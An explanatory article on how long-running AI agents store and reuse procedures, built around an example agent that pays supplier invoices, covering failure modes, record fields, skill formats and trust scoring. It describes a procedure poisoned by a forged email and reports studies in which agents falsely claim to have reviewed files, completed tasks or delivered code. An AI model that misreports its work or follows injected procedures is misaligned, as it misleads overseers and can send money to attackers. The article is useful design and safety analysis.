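# Stored procedures in long-lived software agents: what to record and what to check before reuse

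## What a stored procedure is and how it can go wrong

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to predict text, to choose actions. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a company's payment software. The model writes a tool call, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model uses the updated text to choose its next step, until the task ends. The model draws only on its parameters, which were fixed in training, and on its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time.

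*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent design as episodic, meaning that the agent receives a task, calls tools, returns an answer and resets, losing whatever it learned along the way. This keeps safety simple, since a designer has only one episode to reason about, but it wastes work. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of reusable agent routines, notes that a coding agent that has fixed the same type of error a hundred times treats the next one as new.

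Agents that work for months keep memory outside the model, in files or databases, and copy the relevant parts into the context window when a task needs them. A longer context window does not replace this. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a memory system from a longer context window by the decisions it requires: what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and how to delete.

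Suppose an agent works in the accounts office of a manufacturing company. One entry in its memory might record that it paid an invoice from a supplier, Harrow Packaging, on 3 March. This is a memory of an event, or episodic memory, a term borrowed from psychology. Another entry might state that Harrow allows thirty days for payment, which is a fact (semantic memory). A third might explain how to pay a supplier's invoice. This is procedural memory, and an entry of this type is a stored procedure: a reusable routine in the form of steps, a script or written instructions. Jiang and colleagues compare the division to the one between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something.

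Older cognitive architectures such as Soar were built to keep the types of memory separate. Ding and colleagues observe that language-model agents often keep them all as text in one store, with only a tag to tell them apart.

Jiang and colleagues, who use the word "skill" for such a routine, give a formal definition. A skill is a tuple *S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*):

- *C*, the applicability condition, takes what the agent observes and its current goal and returns 1 (use the skill) or 0 (do not).
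- *π*, the policy, takes the observations and the history so far and returns the next action, or a call to another skill.
- *T*, the termination condition, returns 1 when the skill has finished, successfully or not.
- *R*, the interface, holds the name, the parameters and the type of result.

A tool lacks most of this because it is a single operation with a fixed interface, and a plan usually serves only one session. For the invoice procedure, *π* is the sequence of steps, *T* marks where the agent may stop, and *C* should return 0 for an invoice the company does not owe. Much of what follows concerns procedures whose *π* works but whose *C* or *T* is poor.

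### From one successful run to a replay

The first time someone asks the accounts agent to pay Harrow, it has no procedure. It looks for the invoice in two wrong folders before finding it on the supplier's portal. It then matches the invoice to the purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price), looks up Harrow's bank details and submits a payment of £4,180. The trace of this task is the ordered log of what the agent observed and did, together with the outcome.

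Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Memp*, write out what happens next in mathematical form. A trace is a sequence of states, actions and observations, *τ* = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, …, *s*ₜ), and a reward function scores it with a number *r* between 0 and 1. A builder *B* turns the two into a memory, *m* = *B*(*τ*, *r*). The builder can keep the trace word for word, or a language model can summarise it into a short script. For the accounts agent a summary drops the two wrong folders and puts a blank where Harrow's name stood:

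1. Fetch the supplier's invoice from its portal.
2. Match the invoice to the purchase order.
3. Look up the supplier's bank details.
4. Submit the payment.

The agent saves this in its procedure library, the collection that it can search and run. When a new task arrives, a retrieval step picks a procedure. In *Memp* an embedding model *φ* converts each task description into a list of numbers, and the system selects the stored task *t*ᵢ with the highest cosine similarity to the new one:

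*φ*(*t*_new) · *φ*(*t*ᵢ) / (‖*φ*(*t*_new)‖ ‖*φ*(*t*ᵢ)‖)

The program then places the matching procedure in the context window and the agent follows it, exactly or with changes, which is called a replay. The system can use feedback from the replay to add, revise or delete entries. Jiang and colleagues divide the same life cycle into seven stages: discovery of a recurring task, practice, distillation, storage, retrieval, execution, and evaluation with update or retirement.

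The similarity score depends only on the wording of the two tasks. It does not account for the procedure's age, the state of the payment software or the status of the invoice, so a request to pay Harrow in July scores the same whether or not the March procedure still works.

Replay can still bring large gains. With stored runs and summaries in its context, OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 42% to 78% on test tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and its average number of steps fell from 24 to 15. Results on the travel-planning benchmark TravelPlanner were mixed. The score for hard constraints, such as a traveller's budget, fell from 12.9 to 9.8 for GPT-4o and from 33.1 to 30.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but rose from 7.3 to 14.2 for Qwen2.5-72B. These are old models, and the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current ones. The experiment also favoured the method, because Fang and colleagues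 built the memory from runs already labelled as correct, and an accounts agent at work has no such labels.

### How agents store procedures in 2026

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved its solution to each new task as code that it could call again. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) derived reusable high-level routines from the structure of past tasks.

By 2026 a common form of stored procedure is a folder of plain-text files. O'Reilly's *Agent skills work but the research shows most teams are building them* reports that Anthropic launched the Agent Skills open standard in December 2025 and that Microsoft adopted it in VS Code and GitHub within weeks. It also mentions Stripe's skills for payment workflows. The main file in the folder is SKILL.md, accompanied by any scripts and reference documents the task needs. The template in Nous Research's *Skills System*, the documentation for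 its Hermes Agent, has sections for when to use the skill, the procedure, known pitfalls and how to confirm that it worked. Hermes first shows the model a list of skill names and short descriptions, about 3,000 tokens in all, and loads a full file only when the task calls for it. The model therefore chooses a procedure by how well its short description fits the task.

Procedures get into these libraries in several ways. A Hermes user can walk the agent through a job and then tell it to learn what it just did, and Nous Research states that the agent also creates skills by itself when it solves hard problems. Anthropic's Claude Cowork gained a recorder in July 2026. The user performs a task on screen while describing it aloud, and Claude can reuse the workflow later (Sood, 2026, *Forget prompts*). The Decoder's *Claude Cowork learns new skills through screen recordings and voice-over explanations*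 notes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex. Google's Gemini CLI has an experimental function that reads old sessions in the background and drafts skills from procedures that recur. It reads only sessions with at least ten user messages and three idle hours (Gemini CLI, *Auto Memory*).

The products differ more on admission, the decision that makes a candidate procedure available for use. Gemini CLI holds every draft in an inbox until a person promotes it. *Learning agent skills from production traces*, by Komma, Kim and colleagues, presents Microsoft's Skill Optimization, which saves each accepted skill as a version that nobody can edit later. A developer must attach that version before a production agent can use it. The experimental feature in OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* waits for approval by default, but a user can switch it to automatic, which lets it write new skills without approval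 unless a scanner reports a critical finding. OpenClaw advises against the automatic setting for agents that handle untrusted input, which most accounts mailboxes receive.

### Five ways to pay an invoice wrongly

The four-step invoice procedure can fail in at least five ways. Each of the following is a separate version of the story.

**"Success" meant only that the form was submitted.** On the first run, the payment page displayed "Submitted" and the agent logged a success. The bank was holding the payment for a second employee to release, but nobody did, and it expired. The stored procedure stops at submission, so it has never paid anyone, yet every replay is logged as another success. Komma and colleagues report a real error of this type. A retail support agent promised a customer a full refund of $33.00, although the policy in its instructions deducted $5 for cancellations after two hours.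 The system logged no error, the response time was normal, and other traces from the same week contained the same mistake. A library that admitted every run without a logged error would have admitted this one.

**The payment interface has changed.** The March run did pay Harrow, but in June the bank replaced its form with one that takes amounts in pence, so entering 4180 now sends £41.80 instead of £4,180. This kind of change in the outside world is called drift. A missing button would have done less harm, because the run would have stopped.

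**The invoice is already paid.** A colleague paid Harrow by hand on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent replays the procedure and pays again. All four steps are correct, but they require the invoice to be open, as it was on the first run, and nobody recorded that precondition. Agents can also cause such duplicates on their own. Ding and colleagues describe agents that restart from a saved checkpoint and word the same request slightly differently, so the outside system treats it as new.

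**The approval has lapsed.** The finance manager allowed the agent to pay Harrow's invoices until 30 June, and it is now July. The bank accepts the payment because the agent's login still works. In Ding and colleagues' terms, this breaks the rule that a stored record may influence an action only under current, unrevoked authority. Of the 435 works they surveyed, 72 dealt with authority, the fewest for any of the six properties of stored state they tracked.

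**The bank details came from a forged message.** Shortly before the first run, an email in Harrow's name announced a new account. The agent used the account number from that email, and the number went into step 3 when the run was summarized. Every payment since then has gone through without an error, and the bank can correctly confirm that the money arrived. Screening today's requests will not find the problem, because the harmful text has been in the library for months and the sender doesn't need to send anything more.

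These failures fall into four kinds, and the kinds matter because they call for different responses.

| Kind | Invoice failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Never correct | "Success" meant only submission | Withdraw the procedure and build a new one, since no earlier version worked |
| No longer correct | The payment interface has changed | Repair the affected step and test it again |
| Correct but not here | The invoice is already paid; the approval has lapsed | Refuse this run and keep the procedure |
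| Never legitimate | The bank details came from a forged message | Withdraw the procedure, and anything derived from it, however well it runs |

The lapsed approval needs a different fix from a procedure that is "no longer correct", though the two may look alike because time has passed in both. Once the finance manager signs again, the agent can use the old steps unchanged, but a new payment form means editing them.

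One procedure can have several of these faults at once, and a weak test of success hides the others. A test that only checks for the word "Submitted" on the screen would pass a second payment of the same invoice, a payment of £41.80 and a transfer to a thief.

### Why a bad procedure does more harm than a bad fact

If the agent's memory wrongly held that Harrow allows sixty days, the agent would probably pay late. But the correct term is probably printed on the invoice, so a model that reads both has evidence that its memory is wrong. An error in a procedure is harder to catch because the procedure also determines where the agent looks. If step 3 includes an account number, the agent has no reason to open the supplier register, where the conflicting number is. Agents also tend to copy past runs that they find in their context, which makes them more likely to follow the procedure.

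Ding and colleagues describe this difference in terms of actionability, meaning whether a stored item is evidence that the model may weigh, a preference, or a routine that acts when the agent calls it. They argue that a poisoned skill is far more dangerous than a poisoned fact because calling the skill runs tools that act on the world. They conclude that the more directly an item leads to action, the stronger the guarantees it should need about authority, origin and reversibility, and they find that current systems rarely sort their memory this way. Hermes is a partial exception. Its documentation describes skills as "procedure documents the agent follows" and gives this as the reason the agent does not load them from a downloaded code repository until the user has declared the repository trusted.

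A false account number stored as a plain fact would do the same damage as a faulty procedure once a sound procedure looked it up. A model following written instructions can still stop when something looks odd, while a fixed script can do so only if its programmer foresaw the problem. The risk therefore depends on the form of the procedure and on what its tools can do.

Benchmark evidence on procedures that agents write for themselves is not encouraging. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a test from February 2026, in which curated skills raised the share of tasks that agents passed by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. They suggest that the agents' own skills contained wrong or overly specific rules. The 1.3-point drop is small, but it is an average, so it doesn't show how often a single bad skill ruined a task. The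 pass rate also doesn't distinguish a failed task that had no effect from one that sent money to the wrong account.

That distinction matters a great deal for payments. An agent can overwrite a wrong fact, but it often can't undo a completed transfer, and the company can only ask the recipient to return the money or make a correcting entry. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed offer any rollback mechanism, and they found none that tests whether an agent can reverse the outside effects of an action whose authority had lapsed. The procedure also stays in the library, so the agent will run it again for the next invoice.

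## What the record should contain

The accounts agent's library holds four lines about how to pay an invoice. Neither the agent nor the software around it can tell from those lines that the invoice must be open, that the manager's approval ends in June or that an account number came from an email. A fuller record would have fields for the procedure's purpose, conditions of use, preconditions, tools and permissions, steps, stop conditions, outputs, known failures, evidence, origin, version, last check and expiry. The agent needs some of these during a run. The others are for the software that decides whether a run may start and for anyone who later has to find out why a payment went wrong.

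### When the procedure applies

The purpose should name a result that somebody can confirm without asking the agent, such as "The supplier has received the full amount of one approved invoice, once." "Submit a payment" is too vague, because a run that ends with the message "Submitted" achieves it even if the supplier is never paid. Any test of success compares a run with the purpose, so a vague purpose allows procedures that were never correct to be stored.

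The conditions of use should state when to use the procedure and when not to, so that the agent doesn't run a correct procedure in the wrong situation. Stating when not to use it needs more care, because retrieval already favours procedures that resemble the task. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same software tasks with different skills or with none. They counted a functional failure when the run with a skill failed the task's tests and a comparison run passed. Obviously irrelevant skills caused few of the 125 functional failures they confirmed. In 86 of the 125, the agent got a task requirement wrong or left it out. In 24 it put its work in the wrong place, and in 13 the skill did not suit the environment. They searched for harmful cases, so these figures show how skills cause failures, not how often. For the invoice procedure, the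 "do not use" field should list credit notes, deposits and part payments, because emails about them look much like requests to pay an invoice.

Preconditions are facts that software can test just before a run, such as whether the ledger shows the invoice as open. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists them separately from the activation condition, which triggers a skill according to the agent's state and goal. A request to pay Harrow fits the activation condition even if a colleague has already paid. A successful trace can't establish which preconditions to record, because it shows that the invoice was open but not whether it had to be.

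Badhe and colleagues allow a skill *s* to run only if *T*ₛ ⊆ *T*_permitted, where *T*ₛ is the set of tools the skill declares and *T*_permitted is the set the agent may use in the current context. This rule limits the damage from a procedure that was never legitimate. If the agent may only read the supplier register, a poisoned procedure that declares a tool for editing it will not start. But the rule does not catch the lapsed approval, because the bank login is still a permitted tool in July. The field therefore also has to include the business permission: who allowed the agent to pay which supplier, up to what amount and until when. Writing a prohibition into the record does not enforce it. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes coding agents in production, says that software outside the agent enforces only some of the prohibitions in its skills.

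### What a correct run looks like

Each step should include an expected observation, which is what the agent should see if the step worked. During a run, this is the main protection against a procedure that is no longer correct. If the payment step has the note "the review page shows the invoice total", an agent that sees £41.80 for a £4,180 invoice can stop before any money moves. Expected observations also help with repair. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) points to a system called ContractSkill, in which a step of a web procedure can carry an assertion for software to compare with the page. A failed assertion identifies which step broke, which a failed task alone does not.

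Stop conditions guard against procedures that were never correct, such as the one that ended at "Submitted". *Loop Engineering* reports a similar case in software deployment, where an endpoint accepted a request before the target system had changed, so proof of that system's identity and health became mandatory. The invoice procedure should likewise finish only when the bank lists the payment as settled. The stop-condition field should also state when to give up and ask a person, because an agent without that instruction may improvise.

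The outputs field lists what a finished run should produce. In this example, that is the bank's payment reference, saved in the ledger under the invoice number. A run that cannot produce a reference has probably not paid anyone, so checking for one helps expose a procedure that was never correct. The saved reference also marks the invoice as paid, so another run for that invoice fails its precondition and the agent does not pay twice.

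The known failures field lists past problems and the right response to each. Suppose a payment is on hold until a second employee releases it, and the agent has no note of this. The agent may well submit the payment again, and the company will pay twice if someone releases both. The steps were right for an ordinary payment but not for one already waiting at the bank. If the company withdraws a procedure that was never correct, whoever builds the replacement can use the same field to see what to avoid.

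### What supports the procedure

A record of evidence needs more detail than "Tested: yes". Cho and Gupta (2026) propose in *SCAFFOLD* that each item of evidence should record the claim tested, the versions of the skill and its contract, who or what judged the result, the test conditions, the result (pass, fail or inconclusive), the date and the known limitations. In their example, a company has tested a refund skill for refunds of up to $100 under one region's policy. A request then arrives for $150 in another region, where a supervisor must approve. The old test of the data format still counts if the interface has not changed, but the old tests of the amount and the approval rule do not cover the new request.

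This level of detail can save work. Cho and Gupta imagine an invoice-reconciliation skill with twelve checks, three of which concern tax. A new version of the tax software rounds differently. If each check takes *k* units of work, repeating them all takes 12*k*. Repeating only the tax checks takes 3*k* + *h*, where *h* is the work of finding which checks the change affects, so the saving is 9*k* − *h*. If the record doesn't separate its claims, the agent can only repeat every check or trust them all. The example is invented, and Cho and Gupta ran no experiments. They also accept that an ordinary contract with the same list of dependencies might do equally well. Still, the evidence field is the main defence against procedures that were never correct, and evidence recorded with a date and test conditions also helps to find procedures that are no longer correct.

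The record should include the origin of the procedure and of its individual values, to guard against procedures that were never legitimate. Individual values need their own origin because only one number in the forged-email case was false. Without this field, someone who discovers the forgery can't find the other procedures that used the same email.

The version number ties evidence to the exact text of the procedure. If somebody edits the payment step in June and the record has no version number, the March payment appears to support steps that nobody has tried. *Skill-V* (2026) gives separate version numbers to the skill and its rubric (the list of criteria for judging a run), because a procedure can start to pass when somebody loosens the rubric.

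The last check is the date on which a person or program last compared the procedure with the outside world. It differs from the date of last use, which a weekly run that logs "Submitted" updates without checking anything. Expiry is the date after which software should refuse to run the procedure. The invoice procedure needs two expiry dates, one for the approval and one for the steps. An expiry date is a crude guard against drift, because the bank can make changes long before that date, but it limits how long an unnoticed fault can last.

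### How four formats compare

The Agent Skills *Specification* defines the SKILL.md format. *Skill-Pro* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as an activation condition, an execution procedure and a termination condition, all in ordinary language. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026), a system for maintaining procedure libraries, uses the tuple *s* = (*P*, *O*, *A*, *V*, *F*), where *P* is the precondition, *O* the operation, *A* the artifact (the typed output), *V* a validator that tests the artifact, and *F* the set of known failure modes. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe Zep Agent Skills, a service from their company, Zep AI, that turns traces into procedures.

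| Field | Agent Skills | Skill-Pro | SkillOps | Zep Agent Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Description (required) | Name only | None | Description, completion criteria |
| When to use | Description (required) | Activation condition | Part of *P* | Yes |
| When not to use | Free text | None | None | Yes |
| Preconditions | Compatibility note (optional) | Part of activation condition | *P* | Yes |
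| Steps | Free text | Execution procedure | *O* | Yes, with expected observations |
| Stop conditions | Free text | Termination condition | None | Yes |
| Outputs | Free text | None | *A* | Yes |
| Known failures | Free text | None | *F* | Yes, with recovery |
| Tools and permissions | Pre-approved tools (optional, experimental) | None | None | Tools and environments |
| Evidence | None | None | *V* is a test, not a result | Trace events for each cited field |
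| Origin | None | None | None | Source traces |
| Version | None; possible in metadata | None | None | Yes, immutable |
| Last check | None | None | None | No field; dated outcomes of use |
| Expiry | None | None | None | None |

An Agent Skills file needs only a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. A developer may add a licence, a compatibility note, a list of tools and a metadata map, which takes any text under any key. In *Agent Skills*, Willison (2025) called the specification "heavily under-specified" and gave the metadata field as an example. A company could put an expiry date there, but other companies would have no reason to make their software look for it. The official validator checks only the header, so it accepts a skill even if its instructions are useless.

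This freedom lets people write a skill in minutes, which probably explains much of the format's spread. It also makes skills harder to audit. *Contractual Skills* (2026) points out that rules about approval, privacy and acceptable output can end up scattered across paragraphs, so a maintainer cannot easily tell whether a given skill has them.

Storing a condition in its own field does not guarantee that the agent tests whether it holds. One of Skill-Pro's selection methods scores how similar the agent's situation is to the activation condition. A text about a paid invoice can be very similar to "the invoice is open", so this method can select the skill when the invoice is already paid. SkillOps comes closer to a real check because its planner drops skills whose preconditions do not hold. But Song and colleagues define a "validation gap" as a missing validator, so under that definition even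 a validator that only looks for the word "Submitted" closes the gap.

### How Zep stores a procedure

Zep's service works in five stages. The program that runs the agent captures each attempt as a trace, with its outcome and the strength of the evidence for that outcome. A compiler drafts procedures from successful attempts verified by someone or something other than the agent. A curator checks the drafts, an admission step scans them and decides which become available, and a search function serves the admitted ones to agents. Language models draft and judge the procedures, and deterministic code, which Chalef and colleagues call trusted code, validates their output.

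Zep stores each version of a procedure as a structured contract with typed fields, and the drafting model must cite trace events for every claim it proposes. In the invoice procedure, for example, it would support the claim "the review page shows the invoice total" by citing the event in which the agent saw that page. Trusted code confirms that the cited event exists and that the service may read it. The curator, a separate model role, then marks the claim as supported or unsupported, and an unsupported claim blocks any change that depends on it. A failed attempt may be used to support an entry under known failures, but not to support a step.

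The agent normally sees only a plain SKILL.md file, which Zep generates from the contract without evidence markers or headings for empty fields. Zep also generates a full form for human reviewers, with the evidence marked. Chalef and colleagues rejected the idea of storing only the SKILL.md file because a text file has no access control, evidence links, version history or record of outcomes, and search software cannot filter on its fields. The plain copy is still useful for the agent because it is shorter, any program that supports the Agent Skills format can load it, and it keeps the agent away from raw trace events, which may contain text that an attacker wrote.

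An agent that has only the text of a procedure can't tell which parts are well supported. Chalef and colleagues print part of a procedure that Zep compiled for cooling an object in ALFWorld. One step sends the agent to the cooling appliance and says to expect it to be closed. An open fridge would work just as well, so the appliance probably just happened to be closed in the source runs. A reviewer can look up those runs, but the agent sees only the instruction and might treat an open door as a reason to stop.

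Dropping the empty headings also loses information, because an agent that finds no section on known failures cannot tell whether the compiler looked for failures and found none, or had no failed attempts to look at.

A stored procedure can include a wrong line, as happened in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps. Two versions of a task had conflicting rules, one for items the user had "liked and downloaded" and the other for items "liked or downloaded". The compiler kept only one rule, and in two of the nine test settings agents did worse on that scenario with Zep's procedures than without them. A note that the rule came from a single version of the task might have prompted the agent to reread its instructions, but no experiment has tested this.

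Zep's search partly makes up for the loss by excluding procedures whose applicability fields do not match the tools or environment in the request. But it does not query the company's ledger, so the agent receives "The invoice is open" as text and has to check whether it is true.

### The invoice record

Below is a complete record for the invoice procedure as it might stand on 18 June, two days after the agent first used the bank's new form. The third column gives the basis for each entry, like Zep's citations but in words.

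| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The supplier has received the full amount of one approved invoice, once | Finance manager |
| Use when | A supplier's invoice in pounds is due | Both payments so far |
| Do not use when | The document is a credit note, a deposit request or a part payment | Finance manager; the agent has not met one yet |
| Preconditions | The ledger shows the invoice as open. A current approval covers the supplier and the amount. The supplier register holds an account that an employee confirmed by phone | Company rules |
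| Steps and expected observations | 1. Fetch the invoice from the portal: number and total visible. 2. Match it to the purchase order: same supplier, goods and price. 3. Read the account from the supplier register: entry marked "confirmed". 4. Enter the amount in pence: review page shows the invoice total in pounds. 5. Submit, then open the payment list: the payment appears with a reference | Steps 1–3: traces of 3 March and 16 June. Steps 4–5: trace of 16 June |
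| Stop conditions | Finish when the bank lists the payment as settled. If an expected observation is missing, stop and ask an employee | Trace of 16 June; company rule |
| Outputs | Bank reference, amount and date, in the ledger under the invoice number | Company rule |
| Known failures | The bank holds payments above £1,000 until a second employee releases them. Wait, and do not submit again | The bank held the March payment and not the June one; the £1,000 limit is a model's guess |
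| Tools and permissions | Portal and register: read. Ledger: read and write. Bank: submit payments to Harrow only, up to £5,000 each | Access settings; finance manager's approval |
| Evidence | Harrow confirmed receipt of £4,180 (3 March, version 1) and £612.50 (16 June, version 2). No test with another supplier | Harrow's receipts, which an employee matched to the bank statement |
| Origin | A model drafted version 1 from the trace of 3 March. An employee rewrote the payment steps in June. The text contains no account number | Edit log |
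| Version | 2, replacing 1 | Edit log |
| Last check | 16 June, on the bank's new form | Trace of 16 June |
| Expiry | Approval: 30 June. Steps: test again by 16 September | Finance manager |

On 1 July, software that reads the expiry field can refuse the payment and ask for a new approval. The evidence entry uses Harrow's receipts because the company's bank statement would look the same if the money had gone to a thief. Other entries are less secure than they look. For example, "Confirmed by phone" doesn't verify the request if the employee rang the number in the forged email.

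### Guesses that look like evidence

The £1,000 limit is the most dangerous entry in the table, and without the third column it would look as well supported as the rest. A model that has to fill in a form will usually do so, even when no trace supports what it writes. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), for example, prints a prompt that tells a model to return preconditions and postconditions for each skill and to assume no prerequisite from the caller. Mi and colleagues warn that the model that revises their skills may invent things that were not in the observed runs, so they test each revision against past runs before admitting it.

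Several agreeing checks do not help much if they share a source. Cho and Gupta describe a model that writes a skill, infers what the skill is for, makes up test cases and judges the results. One misreading of the goal can affect all four steps. They illustrate the effect with a standard statistical formula, in which *n* judgments with an average correlation of *ρ* are worth about *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. Ten judgments with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. They do not offer the formula as a way to score a procedure, since the correlation is usually unknown.

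Zep's citations reduce the problem but don't remove it. Trusted code can check that a cited event exists, but a model has to assess whether the event supports the claim, and it can mistake a coincidence for a rule. Some fields are also hard to cite. A successful run contains no evidence about when not to use a procedure, so that field has to come from failures, people or guesswork. The record should label guesses, and software should act on them only to be more cautious. For example, it may ask an employee because of a guessed limit, but it should never skip a check because of one.

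### What a long record costs

Dong and colleagues found that excessive procedure was a more common source of extra work for agents than extra text in the context. They studied 182 cases in which the agent passed with and without a given skill, or with two different skills, but one skill made the run longer and used more tokens, with at least one of these measures more than doubling. Extra text accounted for 46 cases and excessive procedure for 114, including 67 in which the agent carried out more verification than the task needed. Agents tended to treat a checklist as compulsory work. This supports Zep's split between contract and agent file, since the version history and old test results give the agent nothing to do. It also supports letting software test the preconditions, so that the agent does not make a dozen tool calls to check them. The steps themselves still have to fit, and Agent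 Skills recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens and 500 lines for the main file.

Detailed records also take people more work to write. *Formal Skill* (2026) turns written advice into checks that software enforces, and can block an agent from finishing until it has produced the required evidence. Whoever writes a skill must therefore supply structured metadata and reliable Python code, and sometimes design the permitted sequence of states. *Formal Skill* suggests having a model convert an ordinary SKILL.md file as a starting point, but the enforced checks would then include the model's guesses. An accounts department can justify spending an hour of an employee's time on a procedure that moves money, but the record for one that formats the weekly sales report usually needs only a purpose, the steps and a version number.

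## Evidence that the procedure worked

The invoice record cites two payments, and Harrow confirmed both. Before the agent uses the procedure on a third invoice, the software has to determine how strongly those confirmations support reusing it. That depends on who gave them and how well two successes predict the next run.

### Who can vouch for an outcome

The agent, a tool, a person or an outside system can report that a payment succeeded, but each can confirm only what it can observe.

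| Who vouches | Invoice example | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its final message reports a payment to Harrow | It may never have looked at the result |
| A tool | The bank's payment list shows "settled" | The money may have gone to a thief's account |
| A person | An employee matches the bank statement to the invoice | The employee may compare only the amounts |
| An outside system | Harrow's accounts software sends a receipt | A second payment of the same invoice also earns a receipt |

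The agent's own report is the weakest evidence, even with newer models. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files that fitted in their context windows, then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. The agents were under no pressure to lie. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

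Payments are closer to the simulated customer-service desks that Advani (2026) examined in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, where a database shows whether a refund or booking change happened. Agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 47% of the retail ones. The figure was 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result, though Advani notes that one such setting can't prove that the customer's check made the difference. Most runs succeeded, so false successes were only about 6% of the total, but a library that saved every claimed success would still take in one bad run for about every thirteen good ones.

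A second model that reads the trace is a weak safeguard. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts, and none scored above 0.65. The score is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspect than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Confident closing messages misled the judges. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

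Tools are more reliable, but only for what they test. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code to a different branch from the one the requested change used, and reported "Done". The user never received the code. The test results were correct, but no test checked whether the code had been delivered.

A correct final result can also come from the wrong steps, which *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls corrupt success. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 traces with a perfect outcome score contained at least one breach of the agent's instructions. That figure overstates the danger, because the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and the most common breach, sending text to the user in the same message as a tool call, was harmless. But if the accounts agent skips the supplier register,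 takes an account number from an email and happens to get the right one, Harrow's receipt will be genuine and a procedure built from that run will skip the register every time.

### How Zep grades an outcome

Chalef and colleagues use three levels of verification strength: none, self-reported and independent. The service determines the level from the submitter's identity and ignores any level the submitter claims. An agent that labels its own report "confirmed by the bank" therefore still gets the self-reported level.

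A tool or outside system can independently verify an outcome only after someone has registered it as a verifier and set the levels it may assign. A person needs permission to verify outcomes. If two verifications of the same attempt conflict, the service will not automatically admit a procedure based on that attempt.

Retries need their own counting rule, because repeated attempts at one invoice could otherwise look like experience with several. If the bank login expires halfway through a payment and the agent logs in again and pays, Zep puts the failed attempt and its retry into one attempt family, which counts once.

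One successful, independently verified attempt family is enough to support a new procedure, because some procedures run so rarely that waiting for a second family might leave the agent without help for months. Zep labels such a procedure "provisional" and applies stricter checks to it. Its steps may not contain identifiers from the original run, and its stated scope may include only the tools and environments that appear in the evidence. Support from a second family changes the label to "corroborated".

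These rules establish who gave a verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong, as Chalef and colleagues acknowledge. They found such errors in EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office administration tasks. Some of its automatic checks required values that neither the task nor the written policy supplied, so an agent that followed both would fail. Correcting the checks raised scores by 3.6 to 5.5 points. In the accounts office, a wrong verdict is more likely to be a false success, because the bank's confirmation counts as a success even when the payment went to the account in the forged email. An attacker who controls a registered verifier can also forge successes.

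### How many successes are enough

Zep counts a procedure's trials. A trial is a use whose success or failure was independently verified. The June payment to Harrow is a trial, but the March payment is not, because the procedure did not exist yet.

From the trials Zep calculates a trust value, which is the lower end of the 95% Wilson score interval, a standard range for an unknown success rate. If *p̂* is the share of successes in *t* trials, the lower end *L* is the rate below *p̂* that satisfies

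*p̂* − *L* = 1.96 · √(*L*(1 − *L*)/*t*)

At any true rate below *L*, the observed share would be more than 1.96 standard deviations above what one would expect. After an unbroken run of successes, *p̂* is 1. Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − *L* then gives

*L* = *t* / (*t* + 3.84)

where 3.84 is 1.96 squared.

| Trials | Failures | Trust value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.44 |
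| 10 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 35 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 35 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 53 | 1 | 0.90 |

The invoice procedure has one trial, so its trust value is 0.21. If Harrow sends one invoice a month, the procedure will need almost three years without a failure to reach 0.90. Zep calls a procedure "established" when its trust value passes a threshold the customer can configure. Many useful procedures will never run often enough to reach that threshold.

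Even 0.90 is a modest standard for payments, because it allows one failure in ten. The formula also assumes independent trials and a constant success rate. Thirty-five payments to Harrow through the same form mostly repeat one test, so they are weak evidence about a supplier that invoices in euros.

### What the search weight adds

A trust value that starts at 0.21 would put almost every new procedure at the bottom of the search results. Zep therefore ranks procedures with a more generous number, the search weight:

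*w* = (*k* · *n*/(*n* + 1) + *s*) / (*k* + *t*)

- *n* is the number of attempt families that support the procedure.
- *k* is a constant that sets how many trials the starting estimate is worth.
- *s* is the number of successful trials.
- *t* is the number of all trials.

The starting estimate of the success rate is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.5 with one supporting family and 0.75 with three. As trials accumulate, *w* moves towards the observed rate, more slowly when *k* is larger.

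This example uses an invented value, *k* = 4. The invoice procedure has one supporting family (the March payment) and one successful trial (the June payment), so *w* = (4 × 0.5 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.60. If the next payment fails, *w* drops to 3/6 = 0.50. If the next three payments succeed instead, *w* rises to 6/8 = 0.75.

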